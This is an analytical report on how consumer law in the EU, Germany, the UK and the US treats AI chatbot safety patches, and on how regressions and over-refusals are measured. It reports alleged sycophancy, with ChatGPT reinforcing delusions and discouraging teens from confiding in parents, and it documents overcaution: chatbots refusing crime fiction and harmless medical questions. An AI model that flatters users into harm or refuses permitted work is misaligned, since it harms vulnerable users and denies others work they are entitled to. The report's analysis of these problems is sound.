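Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers goods, meaning movable things. US courts have often treated purchased copies of software as goods, and have more often treated software used over the internet as a service. ChatGPT and Claude look more like services, so a court may reject a subscriber's implied warranty claim without considering the disclaimer.

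The word "product" matters in a different area of law, strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries that its defective product causes even if it was careful. A service provider usually has to pay only if it was careless.

Courts have been reluctant to call ideas products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms, because product liability did not extend to the information in a book. Judges took different approaches in later suits over social media. In 2023 a California state judge rejected product liability claims against social networks but let negligence claims continue. A federal judge in the same state examined the networks' features one by one, including their parental controls.

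The best-known chatbot ruling came in May 2025, in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. The company's app offers conversations with invented characters. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed the product liability claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The parties later settled, so the ruling remains an early-stage decision by one trial judge.

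On Conway's approach, a missing age check is a design defect, but an unkind sentence probably isn't. Safety patches are hard to classify this way because a company changes the design of a filter or a reward signal in order to change what the model expresses. US courts generally exclude later repairs as proof that the earlier design was defective, but what the company writes about a patch could be more damaging than the patch itself.

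Florida's complaint against OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product in some places and an online service in others. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists strict liability among the ten counts, along with negligence, public nuisance and violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Strict liability requires a product, but the deceptive-practices law covers both goods and services, so that claim can succeed whether a court decides ChatGPT is a product or a service.

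### What the companies reserve and disclaim

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five large providers with academic research in mind. For ordinary subscribers, the biggest differences are between regions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply outside Europe, and its *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also have regional versions, including one for the UK. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, puts its European rules at the end of its *Terms of Service* (2026) for the chatbot Grok. Google covers Gemini mainly through its general terms, and this report uses the May 2024 version.

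| Company and region | What it may change | What it promises or disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | The services, for reasons that include security and safety; 30 days' notice only for harmful changes to the terms themselves | "As is", with no warranties |
| OpenAI, Europe | The services, for the same reasons; 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user | Reasonable skill and care; accepts that EEA consumers have a legal guarantee |
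| Anthropic, US | Any part of the services, at any time and without notice | "As is"; accepts no liability for changes |
| Anthropic, UK | The features of a subscription, none of which it guarantees | "As is", except that paying subscribers keep their rights to satisfactory quality, fitness for purpose and a match with the description |
| SpaceXSI, outside Europe | Any part of the service, for any reason or none where the law permits | "As is"; does not guarantee that it will correct defects |
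| SpaceXSI, Europe | The service, on a "reasonable and valid basis", which can include a change in the company's direction | Accepts that a consumer guarantee applies |
| Google | Features and limits; reasonable notice of harmful changes except in urgent cases | Reasonable skill and care but no implied warranties; accepts that EEA consumers have a legal guarantee |

None of these companies promises that a model will keep behaving as it did when the customer subscribed. OpenAI comes closest to saying so outright, writing in its European terms that it does not promise to offer its services "in their current form for any particular period of time". Anthropic warns its US customers that its services "are novel and will change".

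OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe promise 30 days' notice of harmful changes to "these Terms". The European version refers to harmful changes without that limit, under a heading that covers both terms and services. A European subscriber could therefore argue that OpenAI must give a month's notice of a safety patch that seriously reduces what ChatGPT will do, although that is a long time to leave a dangerous fault in place.

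Another common clause seeks to exclude statements made outside the contract, such as advertising. OpenAI describes its US terms as the entire agreement about its services, and SpaceXSI expressly excludes statements by its employees and representatives. A Grok subscriber in Ohio who relied on a post by Musk would have to overcome that clause. In the EU, such a clause can't exclude the company's public statements from the conformity test.

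The companies also limit what a successful claim is worth. OpenAI caps its liability outside Europe at $100 or the last twelve months' payments for the service, whichever is greater. Anthropic's US cap counts six months of payments instead. OpenAI requires most US customers to arbitrate disputes individually, though they may use a small-claims court. Under these terms, users are unlikely to hire a lawyer over a stricter filter, so regulators and state attorneys general, who never agreed to the terms, are the more realistic enforcers.

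### Complaints in both directions

American users can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The technology site Gizmodo asked the agency for its complaints about Grok. The FTC said it had 873 that mentioned the chatbot and released 153 of them (Novak, 2026, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*). Many were about trouble cancelling or limits on use. The FTC had removed the complainants' personal details, so Gizmodo could not verify their stories. The complaints show what some people felt Grok had promised them, but not how many subscribers felt that way or whether they were right.

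In a complaint, a subscriber in Minnesota described taking a three-day free trial of SuperGrok, the paid version, and then accepting an offer of three months for $30. Within weeks, Grok allowed fewer generations and began to block nearly every video request. The subscriber retried old requests that had worked, with the same base images and wording, and Grok blocked them every time. The subscriber wrote that this "feels like a bait and switch".

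The test was sensible, and it makes it likely that the moderation had changed. It is less clear whether a promise was broken, because the complaint doesn't describe the images. The phrase also doesn't quite fit. In FTC guidance, bait advertising means an insincere offer of something the seller doesn't want to sell, usually to sell the customer something more expensive, which is different from supplying a product and later restricting it. SpaceXSI had offered this subscriber a plan listed at $300 a month, but for more generations, not looser moderation. The subscriber would have had a more direct argument in the EU, where the service must match the trial.

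Another user, in New Jersey, had used Grok for fiction since December. By May it was refusing to write a kidnapping scene and lecturing the user about morality. This complaint is more sympathetic, because crime fiction is a normal use of a writing tool. By contrast, a user in Texas wanted completely uncensored deepfakes, which a consumer can't reasonably expect a company to supply.

The released complaints also include the opposite grievance. One user alleged that Grok, without being asked, had produced disturbing pictures, including of a child being harmed and of the user without clothes. That user would have wanted stricter moderation.

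The state attorneys general make the opposite complaint on a much larger scale. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it.

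According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), part of the states' argument is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and helping people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while doing these things. Florida's earlier suit is similar, and EPIC, an American privacy group, lists among its demands an order to stop OpenAI misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

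OpenAI replies that its protections for young users lead the industry and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. No court has decided these cases, so the claims against OpenAI are still allegations. A promise that a product is "safe" is also hard to enforce because the word is vague. A court could read it as a promise that nothing bad will happen, which no company could keep, or as a promise to take reasonable precautions.

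A safety patch can help a company keep one promise while breaking another. Sixteen days after the eight suits, OpenAI announced a limit on the details ChatGPT gives about past mass attacks. The states allege that ChatGPT has helped people plan mass shootings. If the limit reduces such help, OpenAI's statements about safety become more accurate. But OpenAI also promotes ChatGPT for deep research and literature reviews, and a historian of terrorism who subscribed for that purpose now gets less than OpenAI advertised.

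OpenAI could have avoided some of the conflict by limiting the change to teenagers. That would have kept its promises to parents without affecting the historian, but it would have done nothing about adults who plan attacks. Verifying researchers individually would be more precise, but it would cost more, and some attackers would presumably lie.

The historian's claim is weaker than the states' in that nobody promised her every detail of every attack, and she can still do most of her research. But if she used ChatGPT for a private project in Germany, she could ask for a small price reduction, and OpenAI would have to prove that the service still conformed. In Texas she could cancel, but OpenAI's terms would let it keep what she had paid unless the law required a refund.

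## When the law lets a seller change a digital service

The historian in Germany may have more than a claim for a price reduction if OpenAI's limit on details about past attacks went further than was needed to keep ChatGPT in conformity. The European Union directive that contains the conformity test also requires a company to supply the updates that keep a digital service in conformity. If the company wants to change the service beyond that, it has to meet several conditions and may have to let subscribers leave with a refund. The distinction between these two kinds of change is roughly the one between a bug fix and a new product.

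### Updates that the company owes

Under Article 8(2), the company must supply the updates needed for conformity, including security updates, and tell consumers about them. For a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the contract. For a one-off purchase, such as a program that runs on the buyer's own computer, it lasts as long as a consumer may reasonably expect.

The buyer of such a program can decline to install an update. If the company warned her of the consequences, it isn't liable for a fault the update would have repaired. A chatbot subscriber can't decline a patch, because the company applies it on its own servers.

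The company can make an update of this kind immediately, even if the contract doesn't provide for it. If the flattering version of GPT-4o lacked conformity, OpenAI could withdraw it within days, as it did, without first offering its European subscribers the chance to cancel.

This test often leads to the same answer an engineer would give. OpenAI fixed a bug when it restored the reasoning time for GPT-5.2 Thinking's Extended setting, and it probably also owed that update to people who had paid for the setting. When it deliberately cut the Standard setting's reasoning time, that was neither a bug fix nor an update it owed to customers.

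Engineers and lawyers disagree when consumers' expectations differ from the specification. Suppose a company's internal rules have always banned detailed accounts of poisonings, but its model has produced them anyway. An engineer would call enforcing the rule a corrective change. But a subscriber who never saw the rule and used the model to research Victorian murder trials has lost something she could reasonably expect, so in law the change probably goes beyond conformity.

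A company may well owe consumers a patch that addresses unforeseen harm to users in distress, even if an engineer would call it an enhancement, because consumers can reasonably expect a chatbot not to deepen their delusions.

The word "necessary" is the hardest part of the rule to apply. When a filter also refuses harmless requests, those refusals are arguably part of a necessary update if nobody could have built a more precise filter in the time available. If the company could have built one but chose a blunter filter because it was cheaper, the extra refusals look like a separate change that was not needed for conformity.

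Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 shows how hard this would be to judge. A subscriber could cite the later, narrower version as evidence that the first blocked more than it had to. Anthropic could answer that it needed the weeks between the two versions to learn what to block, and the Directive gives a court little guidance for choosing between these arguments.

### Conditions for going further

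Article 19 covers modifications, the EU consumer law term for changes beyond what conformity requires. It applies to services that a company supplies or makes accessible over a period of time, such as a chatbot subscription. A change to any component can be a modification, including new weights, a new system prompt or a new classifier. Germany implemented the article as section 327r of its Civil Code. The law professor Tabea Bauermeister writes in *§ 327r BGB und das AGB-Recht* (2025) that the section covers changes for better or worse.

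Every modification has to meet three conditions, one of which is that the contract must allow it and give a valid reason for it. The Directive's preamble gives examples of valid reasons, such as adapting to a new technical environment, coping with more users, and other important operational reasons. Safety is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and it is hard to imagine a court rejecting safety as a valid reason.

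Bauermeister adds that the reason must actually exist as well as appear in the contract. A company could not use a safety clause to justify a change it made to save computing power. The safety clause in OpenAI's European terms should be enough for a real safety patch. SpaceXSI's clause about a change in company direction is more doubtful, since the company can create that reason whenever it likes.

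The modification must also cost the consumer nothing extra, which rules out charging for the patched version. It is less clear whether this rules out a patch that makes each answer use more of a subscriber's monthly allowance.

Finally, the company must tell the consumer about the change clearly and comprehensibly. OpenAI's August 2024 note about "Bug fixes and performance improvements" would hardly meet this requirement. A company should at least tell people what the model will no longer do, though it need not publish details that would help attackers. A separate EU rule, which has applied since September 2026, bans companies from withholding the fact that an update will have harmful effects.

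Article 19 adds requirements if the modification harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way. The company must then notify her reasonably in advance on a durable medium, which means something she can keep and reread unchanged. An email qualifies, but a pop-up that vanishes when she clicks on it or a web page that the company can edit later does not. The notice must describe the change, give its date and explain her right to end the contract.

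She can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change taking effect, whichever is later. She therefore has a month to try the patched model before deciding.

Under the preamble, courts should judge objectively whether the harm is minor, based on the nature and purpose of the service and what is normal for services of the same type, not just on how upset the user is. A person who used a general chatbot for one unusual task may therefore lose the only thing she cared about and still have no right to end the contract under Article 19.

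The company can avoid giving that right by letting her keep the unmodified version at no extra cost, as long as it remains in conformity. This suits a change of style, since the old personality can stay in the menu beside the new one, but it works badly for most safety patches. If the old version was dangerous enough to need a patch, it probably isn't in conformity, and the company would be leaving a dangerous version available to anyone who asked for it.

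Article 19 has no exception for emergencies. The seller can release a patch immediately if it is needed to keep the service in conformity with the contract. A patch that goes further and does more than minor harm to the consumer's access or use requires advance notice, even if someone is already exploiting the model. A court could accept very short notice as reasonable in such a case, but would be very unlikely to accept notice given afterwards. The safest course for the seller is to block only the dangerous behaviour on the first day and announce any wider restriction before introducing it.

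Neither the Directive nor section 327r specifies what happens if a company modifies a product without meeting the conditions. Bauermeister argues that the unlawful change makes the product defective, so the consumer can use the ordinary remedies for a lack of conformity.

### Three invented patches

The first example is a patch that stops a general-purpose chatbot from giving instructions for making explosives. If Jacquemin is right about illicit content, the company probably must supply this patch. One objection is that the old model gave such instructions only to people who asked for them, so a subscriber who never asked already had a good service. The objection has some force, because the conformity requirement protects the consumer, not the people she might injure.

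The classification hardly matters here, because even if the patch is a modification, it does only minor harm to the normal use of a general chatbot. The company's contract must give a valid reason for the change, and it must charge users nothing and tell them clearly, but it can apply the patch the same day. Its legal position would be weaker if the patch also blocked ordinary chemistry homework.

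Suppose a companion app sells conversations with an affectionate character. After reports that some users have become dependent on the character, the developer makes it less affectionate. It no longer tells users that it missed them, and it suggests that they call a friend.

Part of this patch may be a required update. If the old character begged users not to log off, or discouraged them from seeing other people, the developer probably had to stop that. A general loss of warmth is different. The app sells warmth, so the harm is more than minor when judged by the purpose of the service, and users should get an email in advance and 30 days to leave. The developer could instead keep the old character as an option, but only after removing whatever made it unsafe, and some users would object to that version as much as to the new character.

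The last patch is a filter on an app for writing fiction, meant to block requests for attack plans disguised as stories. The filter does this, but it also blocks murders, kidnappings and much of the other material common in thrillers.

Stopping the disguised requests may be necessary for conformity, or at least have a valid reason. Refusing crime fiction in general is not necessary if a narrower filter would work, and it makes a fiction app much less useful. The developer must therefore give subscribers notice and let them end the contract. Even with notice, a subscriber could also claim for lack of conformity, because an app that no longer writes a popular kind of fiction may not match its description.

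The result changes if the same filter goes into a general chatbot. A court might find that crime fiction is a small part of what the chatbot does and treat the harm as minor. The Grok user in New Jersey who could no longer get a kidnapping scene would have a much better case against a company that sold a writing tool.

### What a refund would come to

Suppose a user of the companion app lives in Spain and has paid €219 for a year, which is 60 cents a day. She receives an email about the cooler character on day 120, and the change takes effect on day 150. Her 30 days run from the later date, so she has until day 180. She tries the new character, dislikes it and ends the contract on day 170.

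Refunds under Article 19 follow the rules in the articles on lack of conformity. Within 14 days of learning of her decision, the developer must refund what she paid in advance for the rest of the term, which is €117 (195 days at 60 cents).

If the change was lawful, she has no claim for the 20 days she spent with the new character. If the developer broke the conditions and the service lacked conformity from day 150, she can also recover the €12 she paid for those days, for a total of €129.

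The refund depends on how much of the paid period is left, not on how much the patch removed. A subscriber on a monthly plan who leaves in the last week gets almost nothing. The right to leave is also less useful if every rival has made the same change, or if the user is attached to a character she can't take with her. She can ask for the content she created, in a commonly used format, but not for the model.

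### German rulings on streaming

Three recent German rulings show how courts handle one-sided changes to digital subscriptions, though all three concern video streaming rather than AI models.

In *Unwirksamkeit der AGB eines Sport-Streamingdienstes* (OLG München, 2024), Munich's higher regional court considered a clause in a sports streaming service's terms that allowed the design and availability of the content to vary over time. The court read the clause in the way least favourable to customers, as German law requires for standard terms, and found that it let the company change the make-up, quality and quantity of a package without any reason. It held the clause void under section 308 of the Civil Code, which allows a company to reserve the right to change the promised service only if the change is reasonable for the customer.

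The court also upheld a ban on a clause that offered the service "as is", and it held that the rules on standard terms apply alongside section 327r, so a company must satisfy both. Bauermeister thinks the two are not fully consistent, because section 308 requires a change to be reasonable for the consumer, while the Directive requires only a valid reason, which can be easier to show. She would interpret the German clause rule in light of the Directive.

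A clause as broad as the one in Anthropic's US terms would almost certainly fail in Germany. A clause that permits changes "for safety" would have a much better chance, although a court might still question its scope.

The other two rulings reached opposite results on the same facts. On 3 January 2024, Amazon emailed its German Prime members that films and series on Prime Video would contain some advertising from 5 February. Members could pay €2.99 more a month to avoid it.

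The federation of German consumer organisations sued. In *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* (LG München I, 2025), the Munich regional court ruled that the email was misleading because Amazon had no right to make the change without its customers' consent. Amazon's terms let the catalogue vary, but the court thought that uninterrupted films were a central part of what customers had paid for. It judged the size of the change by the €2.99 Amazon charged to remove the ads, almost a third of the €8.99 monthly fee. It ordered Amazon to send affected customers a correction.

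That calculation was rough, because the €8.99 also pays for free delivery, music and photo storage. The idea could still matter for AI subscriptions, though. If a company removes a function from its standard plan and sells it in a more expensive one, it has put a price on what standard subscribers lost.

The regional court agreed with Amazon that section 327r did not apply, because the section covers only continuous supply and the court did not think Prime Video was supplied that way. It gave almost no reasons. The finding didn't help Amazon, because section 327r also permits sellers to change a service, and without it the company had to find a right to do so in its contract. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Article 19, which covers any digital service that the consumer can access over a period of time.

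A second consumer group sought damages for subscribers, 180,306 of whom had registered by January 2026. It also complained that Amazon had reserved its best picture and sound quality for people who paid the extra fee, and had withdrawn Watch Party, which let people in different places watch the same film together. The Bavarian Supreme Regional Court dismissed the claim in *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (BayObLG, 2026).

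This court read the contract more strictly. Amazon's terms promised music without advertising but did not mention Watch Party or advertising on Prime Video. The court reasoned that years of showing films without interruptions did not amount to a promise to continue, because otherwise everything a company did in practice would become an obligation. It also reasoned that the word "change" in Amazon's email could not prove that the contract had forbidden the change.

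The court also had to decide what was normal for a streaming service. It compared Prime Video with its rivals after the change, not before, and by then advertising was common. It concluded that the service still conformed, but did not work through the conditions of section 327r.

The Bavarian reasoning is more helpful to an AI company than the regional court's. Under it, a subscriber who has used a model to write crime stories for two years can't claim that the company promised the model would keep writing them. The regional court's reasoning favours the subscriber, but it gives companies a reason to announce less, because an honest announcement of a change becomes evidence that the old behaviour was part of the contract.

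The Bavarian court is the higher of the two, and the regional court's ruling was not yet final when the Bavarian court decided. Even so, the Bavarian court's approach leaves a gap, because a service can still conform after a change that was not needed to keep it in conformity, and Article 19 appears to regulate that kind of change. Neither court examined whether Amazon's adverts met the article's conditions. The €2.99 option would not have satisfied the exception for keeping the old version, because that version must be available at no extra cost.

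In 2023 the European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* found that the EU's consumer directives needed mostly minor adjustments to apply to AI assistants that make contracts for consumers. The streaming cases suggest that changes to the assistants themselves could raise harder legal problems, since judges in the same city disagree about a much simpler product.

### Section 40 in the UK

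Section 40 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies when a trader supplies digital content and keeps the right to modify it. The modified version must still meet the Act's standards on quality, fitness for purpose and description. The trader may improve features or add new ones as long as the description remains accurate.

Section 40 does not require a valid reason, advance notice or a right to leave. If the cooler companion still matches its description and remains satisfactory, the developer has complied, even if many users miss the old character. The fiction app's developer would be at greater risk of breaching the section, because a writing tool that refuses to write thrillers may no longer match its description.

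The remedies also differ. The consumer can ask for a repair or replacement. If that fails or is impossible, she can claim a price reduction, which is the likelier outcome for a safety patch, as in the EU. The Act treats her claim as arising when the trader first supplied the content, not when the trader changed it, so the time limit for suing may start before the patch exists.

The Act's list of terms that may be unfair fills some of the gap. It includes a term that lets a trader alter the characteristics of digital content or a service without a valid reason. A consumer could challenge the term that allows a patch even if the patched product meets the requirements of section 40. She might have to rely on that challenge if a court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than digital content, because section 40 would not apply.

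### One-sided changes in the US

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 19. American courts start from the contract, and they distinguish between changing its terms and changing the service.

A company normally can't impose new terms without telling the customer. In 2007 a federal appeals court refused to hold a telephone customer to terms that his provider had only posted on its website, because nobody can agree to an offer without knowing about it. If the company gives notice, a customer who keeps using the service may well have accepted the new terms.

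A safety patch usually changes the product but not the contract terms, under a clause that already allows such changes. Courts tend to enforce these clauses, subject to a duty of good faith that varies from state to state. In 2025 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed a class action over the same Prime Video adverts that divided the German courts. The judge treated the change as the loss of a benefit, which Amazon's American terms permitted, rather than a price increase.

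California law is somewhat closer to the EU rule. A business that materially changes the terms of an automatically renewing subscription must give clear notice and explain how to cancel. But a stricter filter is not obviously a change to the terms, and the law does not require a refund for the unused part of a year's subscription.

The FTC can act without relying on the contract, because federal law bans unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

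The FTC has used this power against companies that broke promises that customers had relied on. The pest-control company Orkin had sold contracts with a fixed annual renewal fee, then raised the fee for more than 200,000 customers. The FTC found this unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld its order in 1988. In 2004 the agency settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected.

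In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to use customers' data in new ways could be unfair or deceptive. Like the Gateway case, the warning concerned the use of data, not a model's behavior.

An FTC inquiry into Nest involved something closer to the removal of a function. In 2016 Nest shut down the servers for Revolv, a smart-home hub it had acquired, and the hubs stopped working. Staff considered whether this was unfair but closed the inquiry without action, noting among other things that few people owned the hubs and that Nest was offering refunds.

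Most safety patches would probably not be unfair under the FTC's test. A filter that stops attacks has real benefits, and a monthly subscriber can avoid most of the loss by cancelling. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company sold annual plans by advertising a particular function, removed it a week later citing safety, refused refunds and offered the same function in a more expensive plan.

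### Business and API customers

Article 19 protects only consumers. EU countries may extend similar protection to small businesses, but the Directive does not require it. Bauermeister points out that in Germany, the specific rule on change clauses in section 308 does not protect business customers either. They can still argue under the more general section 307 that a standard term puts them at an unreasonable disadvantage.

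British business customers have similar protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a seller can't rely on its own standard terms to deliver something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, unless those terms are reasonable. In the US, a business customer depends almost entirely on its contract.

A large customer can negotiate that contract. It might ask for a fixed snapshot, several months' notice before the provider shuts the snapshot down, and a right to cancel committed spending if the model gets worse at an agreed set of tasks. The contract should mention the classifiers separately from the snapshot. A small developer will usually have to accept the standard terms. If she pays only for what she uses, she can stop at any time, but she may already have built her product around the model.

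Developers who sell to consumers are in the most awkward position. Suppose a small company in Lyon builds a fiction app on another company's model. Under the Directive, the small company is the trader. If the model's provider tightens a classifier overnight and the app starts refusing thrillers, users can hold the small company responsible, although it did not choose the change and could not announce it beforehand.

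Article 20 of the Directive gives the small company a right to pursue whoever earlier in the chain caused the lack of conformity. But it leaves the details to national law, and the provider's terms may cap or exclude what the company can recover. Until the company can recover that money or switch to another model, it has to pay its users' refunds itself.

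## Measuring how much a patch changed

Under Article 19, a consumer can end the contract only if a modification does more than minor harm to her access or use. A business customer who has negotiated a right to cancel if the model gets worse has to show that it did. Both need a way to measure the change. Companies usually report an update's effect as the change in average score on a fixed set of tests, but that average can rise even if the update makes the model useless for some users' purposes.

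Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 prompts before and after a safety patch. The chatbot should refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones. The old version handled 900 prompts correctly. The patch fixes 80 of the 100 failures but breaks 60 of the 900 correct responses.

| | New version handles well | New version handles badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version handled well | 840 | 60 | 900 |
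| Old version handled badly | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The company can truthfully announce an improvement from 90% to 92%. But 60 prompts are negative flips, which the old version handled well and the new version handles badly.

Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the flips by all the cases tested, which here gives 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old model got right, which gives 6.7%. A related measure, from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), divides them by the new model's errors, which gives 75% because the patch introduced 60 of those 80 errors. A contract that limits "regressions" to 6.5% would therefore need to specify the denominator.

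These percentages don't measure what a particular user loses. If the 60 prompts all ask for help debugging network code, and a programmer uses the chatbot for nothing else, her success rate falls from 100% to zero even though the model's overall score rises. The 80 repairs don't help her, because she never sent those prompts. If those prompts asked for help with cyberattacks, the repairs may well matter more than her debugging. That would be a good reason to release the patch even though her loss isn't minor.

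### How often updates break things

Flips on this scale occur in practice. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query and compared the grades with those of human assessors. From version 3.1 to 3.5 of Google's Gemini Flash Lite, exact agreement with the humans rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one test set and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. Yet the newer version wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases the older one had graded correctly.

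The effect of an update can also depend on how a developer words the instructions. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, agreement on the first test set fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Developers using different instructions could therefore disagree about whether the update was an improvement.

These updates replaced whole models, and a small patch should usually break less. But an unchanged average score is weak evidence that a patch broke little, since *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains.

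Some apparent flips are only chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) separates real changes from noise with a method borrowed from clinical psychologists, who use it to judge whether a patient has improved. Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. For every question, he divided the change in the success rate by the standard error of that change, and he counted the change as real only if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

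The average score rose by 1.6 points, but this small rise combined reliable improvements on 11.0% of the questions with reliable declines on 10.3%. In physics, more questions got worse than improved. Cacioli also found that comparing one attempt per question would have missed 42% of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes it did find would have been noise. The Grok subscriber in Minnesota who kept resubmitting old requests was therefore using a better method than someone who tries a request only once.

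Developers can limit flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a way to teach a model to decline unanswerable questions while capping how many previously correct answers it loses. A company could set a similar cap for a safety filter. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, with mixed results. That would often be a bad idea after a safety patch, because the old model has the fault.

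### Counting refusals of harmless requests

When a patch adds refusals, many of its negative flips will be over-refusals. Researchers measure these with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Two common test sets are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts. Another AI model usually labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal.

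The over-refusal rate is the number of harmless prompts refused divided by all the harmless prompts. It means little alone, since a model that refuses nothing scores a perfect zero. *AOR-Bench* (2026) therefore also reports the true-refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model correctly refuses, and combines the two in a single score:

score = 2 × TRR × (1 − ORR) / (TRR + 1 − ORR)

Here TRR is the true-refusal rate and ORR the over-refusal rate. Like any average, the score can improve even when one of its components gets worse. If a patch raises true refusals from 80% to 95% and over-refusals from 2% to 10%, the score rises from 0.88 to 0.92, although the model now refuses five times as many harmless requests.

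Comparing refusals is also difficult because harmful and harmless prompts often differ in wording and subject as well as in danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 47 sets of three matched prompts about protein design. In one set, each prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human protein in the first version, a tuberculosis protein in the second and a bacterial toxin in the third. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of AI judges voted on whether it had refused. No judge scored a model from its own company.

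Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Those rates include both justified and unjustified refusals, so the researchers also scored how well each model told risky prompts from benign ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, though it ranked only seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. On this test, at least, Anthropic's users lost access to harmless answers without any improvement in safety.

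*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models from 2025 and 2026 on 7,664 prompts from public test sets and found that they scored close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal sets. The exceptions came largely from classifiers. The input classifier on Anthropic's Opus 5 blocked 794 prompts, including 517 that the test sets had labelled harmless, or 8.7% of all the harmless prompts. The model itself wrote another 790 refusals, so a test that bypassed the classifier would have missed half of what Opus 5's users experienced as refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 classifier blocks, and the two Gemini models had 57 between them.

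Refusal rates differ most sharply in medicine. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended medical questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and all but seven of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Fable 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, refused 0.4% of the exam questions and none of the rare-disease cases.

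If refusals count as wrong answers, Fable 5 scored 79.7% on the exam and Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%. Leaving out refused questions raises Fable 5's score to 96.6%, which measures what the model can do rather than what a user gets. Fable 5 missed 215 questions that Opus 4.8 and both other models in the comparison answered correctly, so the negative flip rate between the two Claude models was at least 16.9% of the questions. Okonkwo and colleagues published these results in July 2026, before Anthropic loosened its biology classifier, so Fable 5 should now refuse fewer of these questions.

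A refusal doesn't affect every user the same way. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used public chat logs to compare nearly identical prompts that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to keep using the chatbot. For the rest he found no clear effect, and with one model, persistent users kept retrying the refused request. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that a patch did little harm.

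### Detecting a change from outside

All these comparisons require answers from the old version. Users can't collect those after the company has patched the model, so outsiders who want to catch unannounced changes have to start monitoring beforehand.

An influential early study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models. It found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the versions were openly different. The study therefore showed how much behaviour could vary between releases, not that OpenAI had secretly altered one, and its figures are now out of date.

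Chauvin and colleagues check for changes in a model version that is supposed to stay the same. Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token it could choose, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token in reply and record these logarithms. They do this repeatedly in two periods, average the values for each token in each period, and measure how much the averages differ.

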